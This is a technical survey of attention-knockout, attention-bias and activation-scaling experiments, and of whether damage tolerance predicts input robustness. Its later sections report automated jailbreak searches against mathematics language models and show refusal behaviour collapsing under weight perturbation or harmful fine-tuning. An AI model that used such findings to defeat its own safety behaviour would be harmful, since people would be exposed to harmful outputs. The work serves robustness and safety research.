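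Suppose a head gives three inputs weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking the first also doubles the other two weights, because the softmax rescales them to 0.6 and 0.4. In general, blocking a share m of the attention multiplies the remaining weights by 1/(1 − m). They hardly change if m is 2%, but become ten times as large if m is 90%.

If the head copies vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ from the three inputs, its output changes from 0.5v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃ to 0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃. The tester would get the same output by keeping the original weights and replacing v₁ with 0.6v₂ + 0.4v₃, the weighted average of the other two. A knockout is therefore an ablation with a particular replacement value, and some of the damage may come from the replacement.

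Keeping the weights and setting v₁ to zero avoids amplifying the other inputs, but it makes the head's output smaller. Won's method was between this and setting the score to minus infinity, which gives the input no attention. It set both the scores and the copied vectors of the removed layer to zero, and an input with a score of 0 still receives some attention.

An attention knockout doesn't remove information that tokens picked up before it was applied, because language models cache the results of processing earlier tokens. Information can also reach a token indirectly. If a question's tokens have already attended to an image, the answer's tokens can still get information about the image from them, even when their direct attention to the image is blocked.

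*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much an indirect route for information can matter. The researchers tested a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One part of it processes the images and text, and another, the action expert, chooses the movements. When the camera overlooking the scene froze at the start, the policy completed 1.3% of its tasks. Blocking the action expert's access to the frozen image raised this to only 4.0%, but blocking the image in both parts raised it to 47.3%. In a version of the policy with further training, however, the same double block lowered success from 25.3% to 18.0%.

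### Checks on a knockout

The simplest check is an empty knockout, in which the tester runs the intervention code without blocking anything. The output should match the ordinary model's token for token. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports several checks of this kind. Generating text with and without the cache gave identical results in all 211 cases. However, two other ways of running the unaltered model produced the same text in only 68 of 96 cases, although the final answers matched in 93. On one set of images, the same knockout lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points with one batch setting and by 28 with another. The baseline should therefore use the same settings as the knockout.

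The tester should also confirm that the knockout took place. Osaka and colleagues count a knockout as applied only if it cut at least one connection, because some answers end before the knockout is due to start.

A further control is to block other connections that carry the same amount of attention. In the three-input example, blocking the second and third inputs together removes 0.5 of the attention, as does blocking the first. If both do equal harm, the cause may be the disturbance itself rather than the loss of particular information.

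Blocking an equal number of tokens is a poorer control, because many models put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across this effect while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, average attention at exactly 100 tokens was 3.7 times its level at five tokens, because the token at that distance was the first in the text. A control that includes the first token could disturb the model far more than the knockout does. It is best to match the amount of attention separately in each layer.

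### When a model needs direct access to an image

Osaka and colleagues used knockouts to find out when a vision-language model still needs to attend to the image. Such a model turns the image into tokens, processes a question about it, and then writes its answer one token at a time. The knockouts blocked attention to the image from the question, the answer, or both. The researchers measured the knockout loss, which is the drop in accuracy caused by the knockout. Most experiments used the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B and simple scenes of coloured shapes.

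The effect of blocking attention depended heavily on the format of the answer. When the model gave only a number, stopping the answer from attending to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy. Stopping the question from attending to the image lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44. The model had apparently taken what it needed from the image while processing the question.

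When the model reasoned step by step, blocking attention to the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points. The loss was still substantial when blocking began after 32 tokens, but small when it began after 64. Blocking caused no loss when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but forced the model to answer immediately, so the instruction was not the cause.

The same contrast appeared with real photographs. Writing out its reasoning made the model depend on the image for longer, but its step-by-step answers were no more accurate than its direct ones. However, step-by-step answers are much longer, so the knockout has more chances to disrupt them.

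Text could replace the image if it contained the right information. A list of every object's colour, shape and position removed the loss, even though it didn't state the count. The same list without colours did not remove it, and neither did unrelated text of the same length.

In a harder version, the model first said which quarter of the image contained a particular object, such as the only yellow star, and then how many green objects were in that quarter. An earlier reply that correctly named the quarter did not protect the second answer from the knockout. A reply that also gave the objects' colours protected it, but an equally long reply that gave only their shapes did not. A second model, InternVL3-14B, showed the same pattern with these replies, but the effect of descriptions was less clear in the two-question task.

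The model's own words had a similar effect. Blocking the image lowered accuracy by 16.7 points when done just before the model first wrote a colour it needed, but caused no loss once the text contained enough to determine the answer.

To check that the early loss came from missing information, Osaka and colleagues replaced the saved image states with those from a recoloured image that had a different correct count. The swap shifted answers towards the new count only when made before the colours appeared in the text. Recolouring an irrelevant object lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 4.6). The swap is stronger evidence than the knockout, because a general disturbance would not be expected to shift answers towards one particular number. It is still unclear whether writing the colours caused the change, since the model's answer may also have been fixed by then.

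### Why zero loss does not show that the image was unused

The direct answers show that a knockout with no effect is easy to misread. Blocking the answer from attending to the image did not change accuracy, yet the model clearly used the image, because blocking the question from attending to it did change accuracy. The first knockout left the question's saved states intact, and they already held the relevant information. Other routes may also compensate for a blocked connection, as other components can for a missing head.

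Saved states can matter even when the visible text is identical. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of an answer and had the model continue from them, with the question's tokens either able or unable to attend to the image. From token 65, they either allowed or blocked the answer's access to the image.

| Were the 64 tokens written with image access for the question? | Image access for the question in the replay | Accuracy without knockout | Accuracy with knockout |
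|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% |
| No | No | 69% | 33% |

With the same 64 tokens, the knockout did more than twice as much harm when the question had no access to the image. In the last row, accuracy fell to about the score a model would get by always giving the same number. A tester therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a model still needs the image.

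A small sample can also miss rare effects. If none of n answers changes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change is:

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 100 images this is 3.6%. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, because some may have improved while others got worse.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

Counting changes in each direction reveals those that would otherwise cancel out. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this for visual distraction in *Back to the Question*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, multiple-choice questions about one image and added five irrelevant images. They counted an answer as right only if the model chose it in every rotation of the answer options.

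The distractors caused the model to fail on 2,323 questions that it had answered correctly without them. It still got 4,118 others right. Huynh and colleagues then blocked various connections in layers 9 to 17 of 28, and counted how many of the failures this repaired and how many of the right answers it broke:

| Blocked connection | Failures repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to all other tokens | 56% | 5% |
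| From distractor images to text | 47% | 5% |
| From distractor images to the final token before the answer | 3% | 2% |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% |

Blocking attention from the final token to the distractors corrected about 70 wrong answers and made about 80 correct answers wrong. Because these changes nearly cancel out, overall accuracy on these questions would have looked almost unchanged.

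Most of the repairable interference evidently reached the answer through the text, especially in the middle layers. Blocking text tokens from attending to the distractors in all 28 layers repaired 57% of failures, only ten points more than blocking them in the nine middle layers. The final token's attention weights showed little of this interference. The token put over 90% of its attention on text, and adding five images raised its average attention to images only from 3.6% to 5.1%. The interference was clearer in the question's tokens, which shifted much of their image attention from the relevant image to the distractors.

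The last row of the table needs more caution because that knockout cuts every image, including the relevant one, off from everything before it, and so may disturb the model much more than the others. Huynh and colleagues had no control that removed an equal amount of attention. They also applied the mask to a model that had never trained with it. When they trained a model with a similar mask in layers 14 to 27, its average accuracy with distractors was 67.0%, compared with 66.6% for the same training without the mask. The broken answers show that the original model relied on these connections, but a model can evidently learn to work without many of them.

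### Redirecting attention with a bias

A tester can also strengthen or weaken a connection without cutting it, by adding a finite bias g to its score. This multiplies the weight by e^g before the softmax rescales everything. If a group of tokens holds a share m of a head's attention, its new share is:

m′ = m·e^g / (1 − m + m·e^g)

In the three-input example, a bias of 1 on the third input raises its weight from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers the other two to 0.37 and 0.22. A bias of minus infinity sets an input's weight to zero, which is called a knockout.

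Dangal and Shakya tested whether punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of" help models carry information across a clause. They added the same bias to all these tokens in every layer and head of four small language models. With a bias of 2, average attention to the tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Behaviour improved little or not at all. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds.

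Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing rather than driving it. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it may seem, because they checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the disappointing results concern distances of 40 to 90.

The rise is also surprisingly small for a bias of 2, which multiplies the weights by 7.4 before rescaling. By the formula above, a single head's attention to function words would rise by 16 to 24% only if they already held about 80% of it. The effect may therefore vary widely between heads, which an average doesn't show.

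In another experiment, adding commas at clause boundaries did less harm than adding random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya suggest that an added comma gives the model another position at which to compute, while a bias only increases the weight of existing tokens. But they put the random words in random places, so some of the difference may come from the better placement of the commas.

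They also argue that a model's loss of attention with distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts. In their main example, however, the model that retained more attention also retrieved facts better. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT retained 18% of its attention level at five tokens, compared with 10% for LLaMA. Two models are too few to settle whether attention loss and retrieval are linked, but this comparison is not evidence against a link.

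### Copying a robust model's attention

Dangal and Shakya had to guess which tokens should get more attention, but Suh and colleagues could copy the attention pattern of a policy that already performed well. They trained a robot policy with one camera image blacked out in 20% of the examples. When the scene camera went black, the trained policy completed 94.7% of its tasks, compared with 22.0% for the original policy. It also attended more to the camera that still worked.

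The researchers then added biases to the original policy until its relative attention to the scene camera, the wrist camera and the robot's own state matched the trained policy's to within 1%. The success rate rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%, which is 6.4% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 0 to 12.9%). With the wrist camera blacked out, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 22.7%, compared with 72.7% for a policy trained for that fault. None of the eight settings they tried gave a statistically significant improvement.

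This is good evidence that these attention ratios do not produce the robustness by themselves. Attention could still play a role, because the biases matched only the total attention to each of three groups of tokens and did not control how it was distributed within each group.

Suh and colleagues also copied the weights of whole parts of the trained policy into the original. Copying the language backbone raised success from 22.7% to 90.0%, while copying the image encoder raised it to 38.0% and copying the action expert raised it to 26.0%. The backbone's weights determine both where it attends and what it computes from the information it receives, so copying them transfers much more than an attention pattern.

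Biasing attention towards the robot's arm-position readings lowered its success rate, even though these readings are still available when a camera fails. Under scene blackout, a bias of 1 lowered success from 24.7% to 14.7%, and a bias of 4 lowered it to zero. With both cameras working, a bias of 2 lowered success from 96.0% to 43.3%. Testing an attention bias on normal inputs as well shows how much damage the bias does by itself.

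Huynh and colleagues' results also suggest caution about crediting attention for an improvement. Training with distractor images shifted attention towards the relevant image, whether or not the model was also rewarded for answering consistently with and without distractors. But average accuracy with distractors was 66.6% without this reward and 69.6% with it, so the shift in attention can't account for the whole gain.

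### Scaling activity in vision networks

Neuroscientists often study selective attention as a change in how strongly neurons respond, and testers can imitate this change in networks that have no attention heads. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) imitated it in VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They gave it two overlaid photographs, or four in a grid, and tested whether it could detect a given kind of object, such as a clock. Without intervention, it was right 64.4% of the time on overlaid images and 55.6% on grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

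Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. To direct attention to clocks, Lindsay and Miller scaled all the units in a map by the same factor:

output = max(0, (1 + β·f) · input)

Here β is the overall strength of attention, and f depends on the map and the category. A positive f strengthens the map's response and a negative one weakens it. Unlike attention weights, the factors don't have to add up to 1, so strengthening one map doesn't automatically weaken another.

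They compared two ways of choosing f. The first uses feature preference, which is the map's average response to the category minus its average response to all images, divided by the standard deviation of its responses. If a map's responses average 12 for clocks and 10 overall, with a standard deviation of 4, f is 0.5. With β at 0.75, attention to clocks multiplies the map's activity by 1.375.

The alternative uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in the map's activity would affect the detector's error. A map gets a positive f if more activity would reduce the error, regardless of which stimuli activate it most.

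Both rules helped most in late layers. Scaling the last convolutional layer by feature preference raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images and 22.8 on grids. The gradient rule reached the same peak in the final layers but outperformed the preference rule in the middle layers, from 5 to 8 on overlaid images and 5 to 9 on grids. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller chose the most effective strength for each category and layer. In control experiments, scaling all maps equally did not help, and reversing the sign of the preferences lowered accuracy.

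The two rules differ because a map's preferences don't determine its effect on the answer. A map that detects round shapes might respond strongly to clocks but mainly supply later units that recognise wheels. Strengthening it could then make the network less likely to detect a clock. The average correlation between preference and gradient rose from about 0.2 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, which helps explain why the rules converge there. Some maps in the last four layers still had a strong preference for a category but a negative gradient for it.

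Lindsay and Miller also found that strengthening maps that preferred a feature in one layer did not reliably strengthen maps that preferred it in the next, and sometimes suppressed them. This may be why scaling every layer at once worked no better than scaling a single layer. When they scaled an early layer using gradients instead, the expected pattern of preferences emerged by the final layer. Gradients may have worked better partly because Lindsay and Miller computed them on overlaid or grid images like those in the test, but measured preferences on ordinary photographs.

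More attention was not always better. As β increased, the network detected more of the objects that were present, but eventually also reported many that were absent. Testers can separate these effects with two measures from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose hits rise from 84% to 98% while false alarms rise from 16% to 50%. Sensitivity stays at about 2, so the network is hardly any better at telling whether an object is present. The criterion falls from 0 to about −1, so the network answers "present" more readily.

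Lindsay and Miller compared attention to a feature with attention to a place, using striped patterns in different quarters of the image. To direct attention to a place, they strengthened the units for one quarter and weakened the rest. Attention to a place improved sensitivity more, while attention to a feature lowered the criterion more. Experiments on people have found broadly the same difference.

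The size of the effects was also roughly realistic. The model's activity had to change by about 5% to match the change in people's performance when they knew what to look for. The match was poorer for an experiment with monkeys, where the model needed a change of about 12% but recordings from one visual area showed only 3.6%. Lindsay and Miller suggest that changes in other brain areas, or in how neurons vary together, may account for the rest.

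## Whether tolerance of internal damage predicts robust behaviour

A network can tolerate internal damage and still fail when its input changes. Few studies have measured both damage tolerance and input robustness on the same networks, so there is little evidence on whether networks with one tend to have the other.

### Four combinations

*No Free Efficiency*, by Liu and colleagues, is one of the few. They trained pairs of image classifiers on different data to nearly the same accuracy. They estimated how much each image helps a classifier learn, then trained one network in each pair on a small set of the most valuable images and the other on a larger set of the least valuable.

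They then damaged each network by removing the half of its weights closest to zero. In a separate test, they used an attack with full access to the network to alter each image in 40 small steps, and counted the steps at which the network still gave the right answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy lost to pruning (points) | Attack steps with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 low-value | 3.2 | 3.9 |
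| | 1,180 high-value | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 50,000 low-value | 1.6 | 20.9 |
| | 12,000 high-value | 17.3 | 10.5 |

In both pairs, the network that tolerated pruning better also withstood the attack better. These results show two of the four possible combinations, high tolerance with high robustness and low tolerance with low robustness. "High" is relative here, because the better CIFAR-10 network was still wrong at nine steps out of ten.

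A network can also tolerate internal damage well but have low input robustness. Zhang, Bengio and Singer's residual network tolerated random blocks but failed completely under a strong attack.

None of the studies covered here clearly shows a network with low damage tolerance and high input robustness, but a hypothetical one is easy to construct. Suppose five units each read a separate copy of a message and a sixth outputs the majority reading. The output stays the same if any two copies are corrupted, but it is lost if the sixth unit is removed. Language models that collapse when they lose a few critical neurons might be real examples, if they are also robust to altered inputs.

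Despite such exceptions, damage tolerance could be useful evidence of input robustness if the two usually rise and fall together.

### Networks that memorise

The best-known evidence for a link concerns generalisation, a network's performance on new examples from the same source as its training data. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that generalise depend less on individual units. A "single direction" is the activation of one unit, or a fixed weighted sum of several. In image networks, they treated each feature map as one unit.

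They expected a link because a network that memorises has to store an answer for every training image, whereas one that finds a general pattern can store much less. The memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, so a random lesion is more likely to hit something it needs.

The researchers shuffled the labels of some or all of the training images to force networks to memorise them. A network can learn that a particular photograph of a frog is labelled "truck" only by memorising it, because no pattern in the images predicts the shuffled labels. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They then set more and more units to zero, in ten random orders, and plotted accuracy on the training images. They used training images because a network trained on random labels learns nothing that generalises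 to test images.

All the accuracy curves started near 100% and ended at chance. Accuracy fell sooner in networks trained on shuffled labels, though more shuffling didn't always mean a steeper fall. Adding random noise to all the units at once gave the same contrast, so the result doesn't depend on removing whole units. Replacing units with their averages did more harm than zeroing them, the reverse of the usual result in GPT-2 small. This may be because units in these image networks often output zero in normal use.

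Shuffled labels also make the task harder, and Jankowski and colleagues found that networks trained on harder tasks tolerate less damage, so difficulty could explain some of the contrast. A further experiment by Morcos and colleagues mostly avoids this problem. They trained 200 networks with the same design on the same correctly labelled images, varying only the starting weights, image order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

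This is good evidence that low reliance on single units is associated with generalisation, but not that it causes generalisation. The researchers varied the learning rate to get a range of results, and the learning rate may affect both. The 200 networks also formed separate clusters rather than a smooth line, although the association held within clusters too.

### Checking generalisation without test data

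If the link is reliable, a tester could estimate generalisation from the training data alone, which would help when labelled examples are scarce. Morcos and colleagues summarised each damage curve by the area under it, which is roughly the network's average accuracy over all levels of damage. Suppose a tester removes 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the units. A network with accuracies of 100, 95, 85, 50 and 10% has an area of 0.71, while one with 100, 60, 30, 15 and 10% has an area of 0.40.

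During the training of a digit network, the area began to fall when the error on test images stopped following the error on training images, which is when one would want to stop training. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area and the test error had a rank correlation of −0.728 during training.

They also used the area to choose between training settings. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 96 combinations of settings, its rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area:

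| The chosen setting was among the | With the area | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 13% | 2% |
| Best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| Best 10 | 98% | 21% |

The method rarely found the best setting but nearly always found a good one. On average, the setting it chose was about one percentage point less accurate than the best.

However, training methods can distort the measure. Networks trained with dropout lost almost no accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share that dropout had switched off in training, even when they had memorised random labels. Beyond that point, the memorising networks lost accuracy much faster than the others. A memorising network could pass a mild damage test by keeping just enough copies of what it has stored, so tests should continue well past the dropout rate. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also made networks considerably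 more tolerant. If two networks differ in such methods, the difference between their areas may reflect the methods more than generalisation.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested eight measures for predicting the gap between training and test performance. One family of such measures is sharpness, which is how much a network's error rises when its weights change slightly, so it is closely related to damage tolerance. None of the eight measures was consistently reliable across networks and training methods. In one setting, even the best measure ordered 16.2% of pairs of networks wrongly, giving the lower value to the network with the larger gap. Morcos and colleagues also said that their own check needed testing on more complicated datasets.

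Their test images also came from the same source as the training images. They left open whether reliance on single units predicts performance on images from a different source, so their results concern generalisation and not input robustness.

### One internal property, two opposite effects

A follow-up experiment did test altered inputs, and it suggests that a simple link with input robustness is unlikely. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, studied how strongly individual units favour one class of image. They measured this with a selectivity index:

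selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one scores 1.

Ablation had given a surprising picture of selective units. In Morcos and colleagues' digit network, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the harm from removing it (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing selective units did less harm than removing others (−0.428). But ablation tests a unit in a network that has already learned to use it. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed how selective the units became, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

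loss = classification loss − α · average selectivity

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The researchers trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained 20 copies of most networks per setting and five copies of the largest.

The test for natural corruptions used copies of the test images with changes such as noise, altered contrast or distortion, at five levels of severity. Lower selectivity improved average accuracy on these images. In the main Tiny ImageNet network, it rose from 13.5% with no added term to 17% with α at −2, a relative gain of about a quarter, though from a low base. Accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption in this network, for 14 of 15 in a larger one, and for 14 of 19 in the CIFAR-10 network.

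Part of the gain from low selectivity could have come from better accuracy in general, because selectivity also affects accuracy on clean images. The workshop paper *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) therefore divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. Low selectivity still helped for 12 of the 15 corruptions on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of the 19 on CIFAR-10.

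The order reversed under deliberate attacks, which used the network's gradients to find the small pixel changes that would raise its error most. With very weak attacks, the results mostly reflected differences in ordinary accuracy. As the attacks grew stronger, the networks with more selective units kept more of their accuracy. To check whether selectivity merely hides useful gradients from the attacker, Leavitt and Morcos made the altered images using networks trained without the extra term. The selective networks still did better on the strongly altered images, so hidden gradients can't fully explain the result.

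These are causal results about training, because the researchers set α themselves. In the reverse experiment, training on varied image distortions made units less selective, and training on attacked images made them more selective. Neither raising nor lowering selectivity changed performance on a set of unedited photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, so the two kinds of robustness in the main experiments don't cover all difficult inputs.

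### Why the effects differ

Leavitt and Morcos explain the reversal by dimensionality, the number of directions along which a layer's activations vary. They measured it by counting the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance. Early layers had higher dimensionality in networks with low selectivity. Altered images also changed the activations along more dimensions in these networks, and more so for attacks than for natural corruptions.

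Spreading information across units could help a network withstand corruptions but not attacks. In a simplified example where a network averages ten units and a corruption pushes each one up or down independently, the errors partly cancel, and the average moves only about a third as far as a single unit would. An attacker can push all ten the same way, so the errors don't cancel. Units in low-selectivity networks also responded more consistently to small changes in the image, which gives an attacker more units to push.

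The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Leavitt and Morcos measured dimensionality after changing selectivity and did not change dimensionality on its own. They also caution that their results may not extend beyond image classifiers.

They did not measure damage tolerance either. Spreading information over many units might make a network more tolerant of losing some of them, and batch normalisation lowered selectivity and raised damage tolerance. If so, better damage tolerance could accompany better performance on noisy images and worse performance under attack. Any claim that a good damage curve is evidence of "input robustness" should therefore specify which inputs.

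### Similar late layers in vulnerable networks

Liu and colleagues also looked for internal signs of vulnerability. The classifiers trained on a few valuable images had larger blocks of similar late layers in their CKA heatmaps. The researchers suggest that valuable images tend to be easy and typical, so the later layers have little left to refine.

Here the networks with more similar late layers lost far more accuracy to pruning, although testers often take similar layers as a sign of redundancy and might expect such networks to tolerate damage well. Pruning thins every layer instead of removing whole ones, so this result doesn't prove that the similar layers were needed, but it is another reason not to infer damage tolerance from a heatmap.

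Liu and colleagues fixed the architecture and training settings within each pair, so the choice of training data caused the difference in vulnerability. They changed both the number and the kind of images, so either could be the cause. The evidence linking similar layers to vulnerability is weaker, because it rests on a visual comparison of heatmaps and nobody changed the similarity to see whether vulnerability changed too. Davari and colleagues had shown that training can produce almost any heatmap with little effect on accuracy. Even a real difference between robust and fragile networks may not cause the fragility. For example, the robot policy gained almost nothing when given a robust policy's attention ratios.

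Another of their measures, the participation ratio, illustrates the problem. It estimates how many directions account for most of the variance in a layer. On CIFAR-10, the ratio in the layer before the output was 10.8 for the more vulnerable network and 28.5 for the less vulnerable one. But in a second comparison, between networks that started from published weights and networks trained from scratch, the more vulnerable network had the higher ratio (25.1 against 14.3). The more vulnerable network can evidently have either the lower or the higher ratio.

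### Three language models under four kinds of change

Liu and colleagues also compared three published language models that solve mathematics problems, each with 7 billion weights. Instruct was trained conventionally, which included learning from example answers. SimpleRL and PRIME skipped the example answers and learned mainly from rewards. To test tolerance of damage, the researchers quantised each model, storing every weight in only four bits and so changing it slightly. To test altered inputs, they used reworded mathematics problems designed to cause errors, and an automated search for prompts that lead a model to comply with harmful requests. They also trained each model further on film reviews and measured how much mathematical skill it lost.

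| | Instruct | SimpleRL | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to quantisation | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy on reworded problems | 89.3% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 91.9% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Points lost after further training | 0.9 | 6.3 | 32.9 |

Instruct did best on every row, which suggests a general link, but the results for the other two models weaken the case. PRIME lost nearly three times as much as SimpleRL to quantisation, yet the two were almost equally vulnerable to altered inputs. Quantisation losses predicted the models' ranking only for further training. Sharpness did not predict even that ranking, because SimpleRL had the sharper error surface but lost less than PRIME after further training.

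Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and these three differ in many aspects of training. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the results as associations. The scores in the quantisation and further-training rows are averages over seven mathematics tests, some of them small, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

Quantisation barely affected the Instruct model's performance on mathematics, but the attack succeeded on more than nine in ten harmful requests. If one behaviour tolerates internal damage, that is no evidence about whether another is robust to changes in input. Even testing the model's refusals under internal damage would not have measured the effect of the attacker's prompts.

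### Following a recovery through the layers

A more direct approach is to corrupt the input and trace how the network responds. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) does this with small transformers that contain only attention layers, and with five published language models of 1 to 32 billion weights. The small models learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 from training data that contained no corrupted sequences. In the main test, the researchers replaced some numbers with zeros but left the last one intact, so that the correct continuation stayed the same.

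They ran the corrupted sequence and patched in activations from the clean one to find where the corruption matters. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position changed the logit of the right answer about 20 times as much as patching an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, intact positions had the larger effect, and in late layers almost all of the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The published models showed the same shift on reading comprehension, science and common-sense questions, though at different depths.

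This is causal evidence about where the relevant information is at each layer, but it doesn't identify which components do the repair. To look for these, Garg and Beck ablated attention heads in the ten-layer model by making them attend equally to all available positions. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time and averaged the results over the ten layers.

| Numbers replaced by zero | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy, all eight heads of one layer ablated |
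|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

The ablations therefore did not trace the recovery to a particular layer. At 10% corruption, the average is unlikely to hide one essential layer, because if ablating a layer had reduced accuracy to zero, the average could not have exceeded 90%. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer and draws on information that accumulates in the residual stream. Other layers may also have compensated, and the ablated heads still passed on an average of the earlier positions, so ablating several layers together or replacing the heads' output with something more disruptive might give a different result.

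The table also shows that a model can tolerate internal damage without being robust to corrupted input. Disabling selective attention in a whole layer made almost no difference at any level of corruption, so a tester who ran only this ablation might have called the model robust. But replacing half of the numbers reduced accuracy from 99.9% on clean sequences to 22.6%.

Training on corrupted sequences improved input robustness. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were zeros. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, accuracy didn't fall to 50% until about 90% were zeros, and accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (99.7%). Training with 90% of the numbers replaced, however, cut clean accuracy to 60%. In Llama-3-8B, similar training helped with most kinds of corruption, but no single severity was best throughout. Repeating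 the head ablations on the retrained models would test whether they also tolerate internal damage better.

Garg and Beck also used a simple classifier to predict which corrupted prompts would fail, based on the first layer's activations at the end of each prompt. On average across the published models, it gave a failing prompt a higher risk score than a successful one 78% of the time. The tenth of prompts with the highest scores contained 2.6 times as many failures as a random tenth would. This evidence is correlational, but it may be more useful than a damage test for anticipating failures because it comes from the corrupted inputs themselves.

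### How a change in weights can imitate a change in input

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some connection. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If the input changes by Δx, the result changes by WΔx. A suitable change to the weights has the same effect on the original input:

(W + ΔW)x = W(x + Δx), where ΔW = (WΔx)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

Suppose a unit has weights (2, 1) and receives the input (1, 1), so its weighted sum is 3. Changing the input to (1, 2) raises the sum to 4. Keeping the original input and changing the weights to (2.5, 1.5) also gives 4. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, so it must respond the same way.

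A network whose answers survive every weight change up to a certain size must therefore also survive every input change that such a weight change can imitate. But a random lesion test samples only some of these weight changes. The ΔW needed to imitate a given input change is one particular pattern, and in a matrix with millions of weights, a random change of the same size will almost never resemble it.

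*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this contrast between random and worst-case changes in practice. A trained model's weights lie in a region, which the paper calls a basin, where random changes hardly affect performance. Outside it, the model's abilities collapse. Larger models have larger basins, but changes in the worst-case directions remain harmful. The paper also proves that the size of the basin limits how much damage any further training can do and guarantees some robustness to altered inputs. This is the best theoretical support for a link between tolerance of internal damage and robust behaviour, but the guarantee may cover only small changes. A tester would need to calculate its limit for the model in question before relying on it.

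### What this means for a safety behaviour

If a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after hundreds of random lesions, this is evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on exact weight values. That could matter, for instance, if the developer plans to quantise the model.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) changed the weights of chat models such as Llama-2-7B-chat in random directions and recorded how often harmful requests succeeded. Small changes had no effect on safety, but beyond a certain size it collapsed almost at once. A model could therefore get a perfect result on a test that used only small changes and still be close to the point where safety fails. The models still wrote fluently after safety had failed, so a check of fluency or perplexity would have missed the failure.

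Counting only harmful answers can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a badly damaged model is scored as perfectly safe because it produces only gibberish. The tester should check that the damaged model answers harmless questions sensibly as well as refusing harmful ones.

Tolerance of random damage is of some use in predicting the effects of further training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports from earlier work that models with larger safety basins needed more harmful training data before their safety behaviour broke down. But this is a correlation across models, and training doesn't move weights at random. The same work found that harmful data took models out of the basin, while a mixture of harmful and safe data could keep them inside. So even when a model's tolerance of random damage is known, the outcome can depend on the training data.

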